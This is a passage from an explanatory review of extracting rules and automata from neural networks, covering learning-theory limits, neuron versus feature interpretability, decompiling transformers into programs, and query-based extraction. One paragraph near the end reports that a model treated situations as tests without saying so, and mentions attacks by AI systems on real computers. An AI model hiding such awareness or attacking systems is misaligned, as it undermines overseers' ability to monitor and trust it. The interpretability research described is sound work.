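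The running time then depends mainly on the number of rules. Learning theorists call a list of k conjunctive rules for one class a k-term DNF formula. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) describes how the time to learn such a formula has fallen. A simple method without membership queries takes time proportional to nᵏ, which is 10²⁰ for ten rules and 100 inputs. In 1992, Blum and Rudich used membership and equivalence queries to reduce this to a power of n times a power of 2ᵏ, where 2ᵏ is 1,024 for ten rules. The 2025 algorithm reduces the exponent from k to roughly √k.

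Membership queries are essential here. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) proves that no fast algorithm can learn even about log n rules from equivalence queries alone if its proposals must also be lists of conjunctive rules. Using equivalence queries is also difficult, because answering them exactly for a network means solving the checking problem above.

Without a limit on the number of rules, membership queries may not help at all. Angluin and Kharitonov (1995), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, derived two results from cryptography. The first assumes an encryption system that stays secure even if an attacker can request the decryption of any message except the one under attack. The function to be learned returns yes for every message that decrypts to 1. A membership query is then a request for a decryption, so an algorithm that learned the function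 from queries would break the encryption.

Angluin and Kharitonov showed that if, for example, factoring certain large numbers is hard, no fast pedagogical method can learn to predict the answers of every network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers, even with 75% accuracy. This limit holds even if the extracted model does not have to be readable. It does not apply to methods that read the weights, which in this construction contain the secret key.

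The second result concerns lists of conjunctive rules and uses digital signatures. Angluin and Kharitonov attach a signature to each input and change the rules so that they return no unless the signature is valid. The learner receives signed examples but can't forge signatures, so any query about a new case returns no. So if secure signatures exist, such lists are either learnable without membership queries (under mild limits on rule size and data complexity) or not learnable even with them. An extraction algorithm would face much the same problem with a network that responds only to realistic inputs.

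This argument applies only when the learner cannot generate the data itself. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help when the learner can generate the data, and Jeffrey Jackson later found a fast algorithm for the case where all inputs are equally likely.

### Recurrent networks

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that fast algorithms can decide whether two DFAs accept the same strings. But comparing an automaton with a recurrent network can be impossible. Reda Marzouk and Colin de la Higuera prove this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* for recurrent language models with ReLU units and automata, where both the model and the automaton assign a number to each string.

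Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof relies on a construction by Hava Siegelmann and colleagues. A hidden unit can store a whole stack of 0s and 1s as the digits of a single fraction, and two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that runs one more step of a chosen program each time it reads the symbol a. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the program stops. While that unit is at 0, the network gives a string of n a's the value 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, exactly as a certain single-state automaton does. The two are therefore equivalent only if the program never stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide equivalence either. It is also not always possible to compute a distance between the two models, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

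Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is then EXP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it quickly in every case.

If each model's probabilities over all strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than a given amount. For a difference of 1 percentage point, it goes through the strings until those checked account for at least 99% of the probability in each model. Every remaining string has a probability of at most 1% in both models, so the difference cannot exceed 1 point. This may require checking an enormous number of strings, and the problem is still NP-hard when string length is limited.

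That last result also covers LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision, so it looks more relevant to practice. However, the proof uses a trivial network that gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths at once. The proof therefore does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is equally hard.

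Undecidability depends on unlimited precision, because a longer stack needs a fraction with more digits. A network with 50 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸¹, so it is a finite automaton. An algorithm could in principle compare it with another finite automaton, but no computer could list that many states.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

All these proofs construct their hard networks from a formula, a cipher or a computer program. They do not show whether training on ordinary data produces such networks. The experimental results are mixed. Weiss and colleagues quickly extracted correct automata from their Tomita networks, and MofN needed only nine rules for a promoter network, but even 10,000 of Thrun's rules did not cover all the robot arm's positions.

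The theorems are also about how computation grows with problem size, which matters little for small problems. A network with 20 true-or-false inputs has about a million possible combinations of input values, and a computer can try them all.

Accepting approximate answers removes some of the difficulty. The number of random inputs needed to limit how often the rules are likely to disagree with the network does not depend on the network's size, and ECLAIRE's running time shows that approximate rules can be quick to find. The cryptographic results are harder to avoid because they rule out even rough predictions.

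Some guarantees hold when the network's function is regular enough. Craven cites a 1996 proof by Kearns and Mansour that ordinary tree learners such as C4.5 can reach any desired accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test predicts the answer slightly better than guessing. The tree may have to be very large, though. A network that has learned parity fails this condition for trees with one input per test, because no single input gives any information about the answer when all inputs are equally likely.

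## Can a transformer's weights be turned into rules or programs?

Before extracting rules from a network's weights, researchers have to decide what the rules will refer to. MofN's rules refer to units that kept the names KBANN had given them. Nobody names a transformer's parts before training, so researchers have to find parts whose meaning they can identify.

The obvious candidates for a rule's conditions are neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued against using them because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone reading a rule with the condition "this neuron is on" would not know which of the two was in the image.

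### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron values. (Work on transformers calls these directions features.) Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

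To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the products. If only A is present, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative results into 0. If A and B are present together, each gives only 0.5, so the results are less reliable. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. But it makes the neurons harder to interpret, because the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts.

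Large networks have much more room for this. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3%, so a network can represent far more than 1,000 concepts there with little interference.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network with two neurons doesn't need superposition to represent two concepts, but if it represents them as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron still responds to both.

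If concepts are directions, a sparse autoencoder can look for them. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector x of internal values as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature in x, which is never negative. Training penalizes both differences between the two sides and the use of many features at once.

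Rules can then refer to features instead of neurons. But the sum never matches x exactly, so the rules only approximate the network. Someone also has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A convincing name for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned that concept.

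### The case for single neurons

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this detour is unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition in 2019. In that example, a car feature in Inception v1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, since it responds to a V shape that both share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

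Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture, but with the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds of car. This differs from what superposition would lead us to expect, which is that smaller networks would mix more unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they have fewer neurons.

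For language models, the evidence is more tentative. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. When Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

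The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the inputs belong together. But a rule needs a condition that a reader can check on a new input, and nobody who knew only about "iy" would expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself". Cammarata says the figures come from preliminary audits and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

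*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what they do. AI agents described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. A second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This comparison is easy because a vague description such as "sports" could separate football reports from random text without capturing what the neuron responds to.

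A harder test replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have one dominant role, but some are polysemantic.

### What a neuron detects and what it contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

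In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also tested the objection that networks spread facts over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

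Based on these findings, neurons work better as the conclusion of a rule than as its conditions. The rule for the "John" neuron has a clear conclusion, but its conditions are a list of unrelated situations, so even a neuron with a simple output may need many rules.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But adding a neuron's output to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

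In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour with neurons takes about as few units as explaining it with sparse autoencoder features. If that holds generally, adding a second network, the autoencoder, does little to shorten an explanation.

### How many neurons does one answer need?

Even if every neuron has a readable meaning, an answer may depend on too many of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero on each token, and the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, not counting an intact feed-forward network that processes every token, so a model with 40 layers would still use 12,800 neurons for each token.

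The number of neurons needed per token grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if a larger model's neurons are just as readable, each token it produces may therefore need a much longer explanation.

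*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata's results with Inception v1 suggest that the architecture of early image networks may partly explain this, so the AlexNet result is weak evidence about current language models.

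According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made the broader objection that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Naming neurons does not answer it, because an explanation also has to cover how thousands of them interact.

### Turning attention weights into rules

The dispute over neurons concerns feed-forward networks. A full set of rules would also have to describe attention.

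In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They took features from sparse autoencoders at the input and output of each attention head, and used the head's weights to calculate how input features affect each output feature.

For every output feature, they calculate two kinds of score. The attention score of a pair of input features shows how strongly a position with one feature attends to a position with the other. The value score shows whether the attended feature then raises or lowers the output feature. If d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, u is the direction of the output feature, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's query, key and value weights, then

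attention score = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u.

The two scores lead to three types of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** combine high attention with a positive value score. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules** combine high attention with a negative value score. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English".
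- **Counting rules** arise when promoting and suppressing words compete, so the result depends on how often each occurs.

A small example shows how one head can produce all three. Suppose that at the word "speaks", each earlier "Vancouver" receives an attention of 2, each "Montreal" receives 3, and all other words together receive 1. The head divides these numbers by their total. Let the value score be 1 for "Vancouver", −1 for "Montreal" and 0 for everything else:

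| Earlier words | Effect on "English" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 2/3 = 0.67 | on |
| Vancouver, Montreal | (2 − 3)/6 = −0.17 | off |
| Vancouver, Vancouver, Montreal | (4 − 3)/8 = 0.13 | weakly on |

The texts that activate this feature most strongly would all mention Vancouver but not Montreal. Someone trying to explain the feature from these texts would therefore find the skip-gram rule and miss the other two.

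### How good were the attention rules?

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of input features, so 25,000 features would give 625 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues therefore took the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by using a small set of training data to estimate how much each pair affects the output feature. The second ranking identified more of the feature's activations with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives.

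They tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen output features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 pieces of text with the strongest activations and 100 random pieces on which the feature was completely off, then used half of these texts for training and half for evaluation. The rules predicted that a feature was on if any of its skip-gram patterns occurred. They measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real), recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted), and F1, which combines the two.

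Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, and some features needed far fewer. One first-layer feature responded mainly to "If" followed later by "then", and a single rule explained most of its behaviour.

The test is easier than working on ordinary text would be, however, because it leaves out weak activations and half of its examples are positive. For example, a set of rules that fires on 90% of the texts where a feature is on and 10% of those where it is off has a precision of 90% in a balanced test. If the feature is on for only 1% of ordinary text, the same error rates give a precision of about 8%.

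Rules for later layers scored lower and needed more patterns. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may describe those layers less well. Later layers may also need longer patterns, such as three words in a certain order, because their inputs combine information from several positions. In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so a reader can check the rule directly against the text. Expressing a later layer's rule in tokens requires substituting the rules of earlier layers into it, but the method has no rules for the feed-forward networks in between.

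The method also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and determines what the head passes on. A head that attends to an adjective in the previous position breaks this assumption, because the position attracts attention while the word's meaning affects the output.

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's strongest skip-gram pattern and checked for a distractor, meaning another input feature that received more attention and had a negative value score. They give the share of output features with a distractor as over a fourth in the abstract, over a third in the introduction and a majority in the results section. The two lower figures appear to refer to the first layer, which may explain why the majority figure is higher. Texts that contained a distractor tended to have lower activations, but only a small share of the texts with a skip-gram pattern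 contained its distractor, so many absence rules may seldom affect the output. The paper reports only a few examples of counting rules.

### Translating a transformer into a program

Rules about pairs of features explain one head at a time. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated entire small transformers into programs. Their language, D-RASP, starts with two variables. *Token* records which symbol stands at each position, and *pos* records the position's number. Programs build new variables from these with four operations:

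- *select* gives every pair of positions a score for how strongly one should attend to the other;
- *aggregate* turns these scores into attention weights and uses them to average a variable over the current and earlier positions;
- *element_wise_op* applies a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does;
- *project* turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

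At the start of a transformer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The translation writes each part as a *select* operation and multiplies out its weights. For the token-with-token part, this gives a table with a row and a column for every symbol, which shows, for example, how strongly an "a" attends to a "b".

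Because the tables refer to symbols and positions, the attention layers can be described without choosing between neurons and features. The number of lines doesn't depend on the number of values in the residual stream. The feed-forward networks remain arbitrary functions, although their inputs are now readable variables.

The drawback is that the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with four attention heads per layer, each head in the first layer adds a token variable and a position variable, and the feed-forward network adds one more, so the two original variables become 11. Each head in the second layer therefore has 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of variables, compared with four in the first layer.

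### The linear layer-norm assumption

The translation is exact under one condition, which concerns layer normalization. At several points in the network, this operation subtracts the average from the values at a position and divides the results by the values' standard deviation, a measure of their spread. For example, the values 1 and 3 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1 and 1. The values 2 and 6 become −1 and 1 too, because their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.

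Because the divisor depends on all the values together, the effects of tokens and positions no longer separate into a sum. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that fixed multipliers can replace the division without noticeably changing the network's answers. This is reasonable if the spread stays about the same across inputs. They cite 2025 work by other researchers who fine-tuned language models to meet this condition with little loss of performance. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, the condition tended to hold for models that generalized to longer inputs.

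### Removing the unnecessary lines

The next step shortens the program. For each operation, the method tries to replace inputs with zero or a constant. It learns which inputs to remove by trying to remove as many as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the model's. Since the full program can be too long to write out, the method unfolds and prunes it in stages.

It then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple primitives. For example, one primitive matches positions that hold the same token, and another matches each position with the one before it. If no primitive works for a table, the method looks for a table of whole numbers with as many zeros as possible. If no primitive works for a function, a person has to study its inputs and outputs.

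Huang and colleagues evaluate each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's top prediction agrees with the model's at every scored position. They count a program as faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and choose the shortest faithful program.

The program for finding the most frequent character in a string has three lines. Its steps are easy to follow for the string "babcba", leaving aside the special markers that the model adds:

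1. Represent "a", "b" and "c" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and average these vectors over the string. This gives (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), the share of each character.
2. Use the shares as the scores for the possible answers.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities. The answer "b" gets the highest one.

The program does not use *pos*, and an average works for strings of any length, so it also explains why the model can handle strings longer than those in its training data.

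Huang and colleagues obtained a three-line program from two models, one with a single layer and one with four. The full translation had 56 lines for the one-layer model and 16,201,616 for the four-layer model. The second translation is so long mostly because it repeats itself, with separate lines for every route through the network. The more useful finding is that the four-layer model had learned nothing more complicated than the one-layer model.

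### What other programs look like

Another program copies a string in which no symbol occurs twice. It first labels each position with the symbol before it. It then finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and outputs the symbol there. If the string is "CAB" and the model has just written "C", the program outputs "A", because "C" comes before "A" in the string. Earlier researchers had found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in language models and had predicted that transformers would copy this way.

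The program for brackets nested up to four levels deep has to track the number of open brackets using averages, which give each symbol's share of the string but not its count. It does this by comparing the shares with that of the single start marker at the beginning of the string. After the start marker and "aab", where "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The difference between the shares of "a" and "b" equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows another "a" as long as this difference is less than four times the marker's share.

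A short program can still be hard to read. In the program for sorting numbers, each number attends mainly to slightly larger ones, so in the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the 4 attends mainly to the 9. The program stores this pattern in a table, which would have 2,500 entries for 50 different numbers, but the entries don't add to the line count. No primitive could replace the table or the function that follows it. Huang and colleagues worked out what the function does by looking at twelve sample inputs.

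### Which models could be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers on inputs shorter than 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they kept the model that generalized best. On the formal languages, the models had to predict which symbols could come next:

| Tasks | Did the model generalize to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
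|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

This pattern supports an existing conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues therefore interpret the failures on models that did not generalize as evidence that those models contain no short program. But decompilation also failed for five languages on which the models did generalize, so failure alone does not show that a model contains no such program. For example, it failed for brackets nested up to three levels deep because the model did not satisfy the layer-norm assumption, but it worked for maximum depths of two, four and twelve.

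The method is also least useful where rules could expose a mistake. A model that relies on an unreliable shortcut usually fails on longer inputs, and the method then produces no faithful program to inspect. By contrast, Weiss and colleagues' automaton extraction found strings that revealed such errors in recurrent networks.

How strict the 90% threshold is depends on the task. If a model gives a single answer, the program may disagree with it on up to one input in ten. If a model outputs 50 symbols and its disagreements with the program are independent, a match accuracy of 90% requires them to agree on about 99.8% of symbols. In both cases, the disagreements could all involve one unusual kind of input. Because Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program above the threshold, they may discard a longer one that describes such inputs correctly.

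These programs deserve more trust than their match accuracy alone would justify, because each begins as a translation of the model's own weights, and pruning tests which connections affect the answer. A program that TREPAN or L* learned from the model's outputs could match the model but work quite differently inside. The later simplifications weaken this advantage somewhat, because they refit functions and tables to reproduce the model's outputs.

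Earlier researchers had mostly recovered RASP programs from transformers that the tool Tracr had built from such programs, or had trained transformers with a special design. Like KBANN, those approaches require control over how the network is built or trained. Huang and colleagues worked with ordinarily trained transformers, but only small ones, each trained on a single artificial task. Their method also requires a position encoding that most current language models do not use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single table covering every pair of tokens would have 10 billion entries.

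Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are too varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads in real models make this plausible, but they did not test it.

### Complete accounts of large models

In 2025 and 2026, two leading laboratories moved away from trying to explain large models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly, measuring its progress with experiments.

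A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by dividing it into readable components and describing how they interact, as decompositional methods also try to do. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

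One alternative is to describe a model's activations in ordinary text instead of extracting rules. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write these descriptions and a second to reconstruct the activations from them. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release showed cases in which it treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Such descriptions are easy to read, but each covers the model's state at one moment and does not give the conditions that produce it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the text to be faithful.

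Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss unwanted behaviour. Anthropic also needs to investigate past incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Investigators need to find out what drove the model's decisions in one particular case, and they cannot wait for rules that cover every input.

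## What can be extracted from a transformer by querying it?

Someone studying a closed model cannot see its weights or internal values. They can only send it text and read what comes back, which limits them to pedagogical methods.

Transformers are harder to query usefully than earlier networks. They have no recurrent state to divide into cells, because attention draws on every earlier position at each step and no single vector has to hold everything the model will use later. Their inputs are also text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, almost all of them gibberish. Finally, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, while L* requires yes-or-no answers.

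### Moore machines from small transformers

A Moore machine is a DFA in which each state has an output label from any finite set, instead of just "accept" or "reject". Take strings in which 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it, with no nesting. The machine needs three states:

| State | Accept the string? | What may come next? |
|---|---|---|
| no open bracket | yes | 0 or the end |
| one open bracket | no | 1 |
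| reject state (the string already contains a mistake) | no | nothing |

Researchers train transformers to predict the state or the labels in either of the other columns. In each case, a model that learns the task perfectly behaves like a Moore machine.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, extended L* so that its table holds labels instead of yes-or-no answers. To find counterexamples, they used Weiss and colleagues' method for recurrent networks, but replaced the recurrent state with the transformer's internal values just before the final output step. These values only need to identify the state the string has led to, because the transformer processes the whole string again for each query. Because the search uses internal values, the method is eclectic, and outsiders could use it on a closed model only if they found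 counterexamples some other way.

One study trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven regular languages and tested them on strings of 100. When the transformers learned to predict states, extraction recovered the intended machine from all three networks for each of five languages, and from two of the three networks for each of the other two languages.

One of those two was parity, the strings with an odd number of 1s, and the transformers had not learned it. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the test strings they were right only 46% of the time. There, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of the predictions. As with recurrent networks, the search can stop before it reaches a string that the network gets wrong, so extracting a correct machine does not prove that the transformer learned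 the language.

Adriaensen and Maene then trained transformers only on valid strings, as some earlier studies had done. The scores below cover the last ten positions of the test strings:

| Language | Does its machine have a reject state? | Transformer's accuracy | Fidelity of the extracted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | yes | 0% | 100% |
| Starts with 1 | yes | 42% | 100% |
| Brackets without nesting | yes | 0% | 100% |
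| Brackets nested up to twice | yes | 0% | 62% |
| Position on a row of two squares | no | 100% | 100% |
| Position on a row of three squares | no | 99% | 99% |
| Odd number of 1s | no | 47% | 52% |

In the first three rows, each extracted machine is the intended machine without its reject state, which explains the transformers' failures. Valid strings never pass through that state, so the training data contained no example of it. For instance, a network that accepts everything makes no mistakes on training strings that contain only 1s.

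The other finding concerns sequence accuracy, a common score for models that predict which symbols may come next. A string counts as accepted if the model allows every symbol in it and allows the string to end after the last one. Once the model forbids a symbol in the string, its later predictions don't affect the result.

Suppose a model has learned the brackets language as a row of two squares, where 0 moves right, 1 moves left, and a move past either end has no effect. On the left square it allows 0 or the end of the string, and on the right square it allows only 1. For the string 001, it correctly forbids the second 0, so the score counts the string as rejected. But the second 0 leaves the model on the right square, the 1 moves it left, and it then predicts that the string may end. It would have perfect sequence accuracy without having learned the reject state. Adriaensen and Maene derived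 this from the machines and did not measure it in a trained transformer.

### A recurrent stand-in

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) worked around the transformer's lack of a recurrent state by training a recurrent network to imitate BERT, a transformer used to classify text. The recurrent network learned to give the same answers as BERT and to end each string in a state close to the vector BERT uses for its decision. They then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues.

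BERT learned 11 of the 16 regular languages. The extracted automata agreed with it on every string for eight of them and on at least 95% of strings for the other three. For four of the five languages BERT did not learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

The fifth was parity. The automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, but the stand-in it was extracted from agreed with BERT on only 49.9%. This could be because BERT gave almost every string the same answer and the extraction stopped early, at a one-state automaton that happened to give that answer too.

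For languages that BERT struggled with, some extracted automata had about 30 states, while the intended ones usually had fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had memorized common patterns instead of learning the rule. But one of these automata, for binary numbers divisible by 3, disagreed with BERT on 31% of strings, so some of its states may describe the stand-in rather than BERT. Adriaensen and Maene make a similar objection, and their results show that extraction can work without a stand-in.

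### When the answer is a probability

A model rarely gives exactly the same next-symbol probabilities after two different prefixes, even if the prefixes represent the same state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore adapted L* to treat probabilities as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. The resulting matches can conflict. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58.

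*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) avoids such conflicts by sorting probabilities into fixed bands. It also makes the input space manageable by pairing GPT-2 with a guide, an automaton that limits which symbols may come next. In one experiment, the guide allowed only digits, and GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1. Statistical tests found no significant difference between 10,000 of these numbers and 10,000 generated by the extracted automaton. With all 994 of GPT-2's number tokens allowed, the two sets still matched when sorted into ten ranges but differed clearly when sorted into 20.

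Their other experiment shows how much the form of a query can matter. The guide allowed ten subjects after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", and kept only the two most likely. GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can treat "medicine" as one token or as three, depending on a setting for spaces:

| Sentence | With the space setting on | With the space setting off |
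|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Someone studying bias in GPT-2 would report different associations depending on a technical setting that has nothing to do with gender.

Such methods need the model's probabilities. If a closed model returns only text, an outsider has to estimate them by repeating the query and counting the answers. Estimating a probability near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 repetitions.

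Theoretical work has so far done little to make extraction from transformers practical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, using a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows. The method has not been tried on real transformers in that paper.

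### Testing a model against a known map

If the correct automaton is already known, queries can test whether a model behaves like it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Both use the same definition of a state as L*.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after each. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after only one of them. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold (1% in the main experiment).

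That experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the shortest routes, on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and on random walks.

All three models usually produced valid routes between new pairs of places, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The tests gave a very different picture:

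| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Compression: same continuations allowed | Distinction: real differences recognized | Distinction: reported differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The problem did not show up in next-turn scores because many intersections allow the same turns. A model that fails to distinguish two of them makes no visible mistake until it reaches a turn that is legal on only one of the two routes. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

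They also reconstructed a map from routes generated by the random-walk model. The algorithm kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route could not otherwise fit. The resulting map had streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

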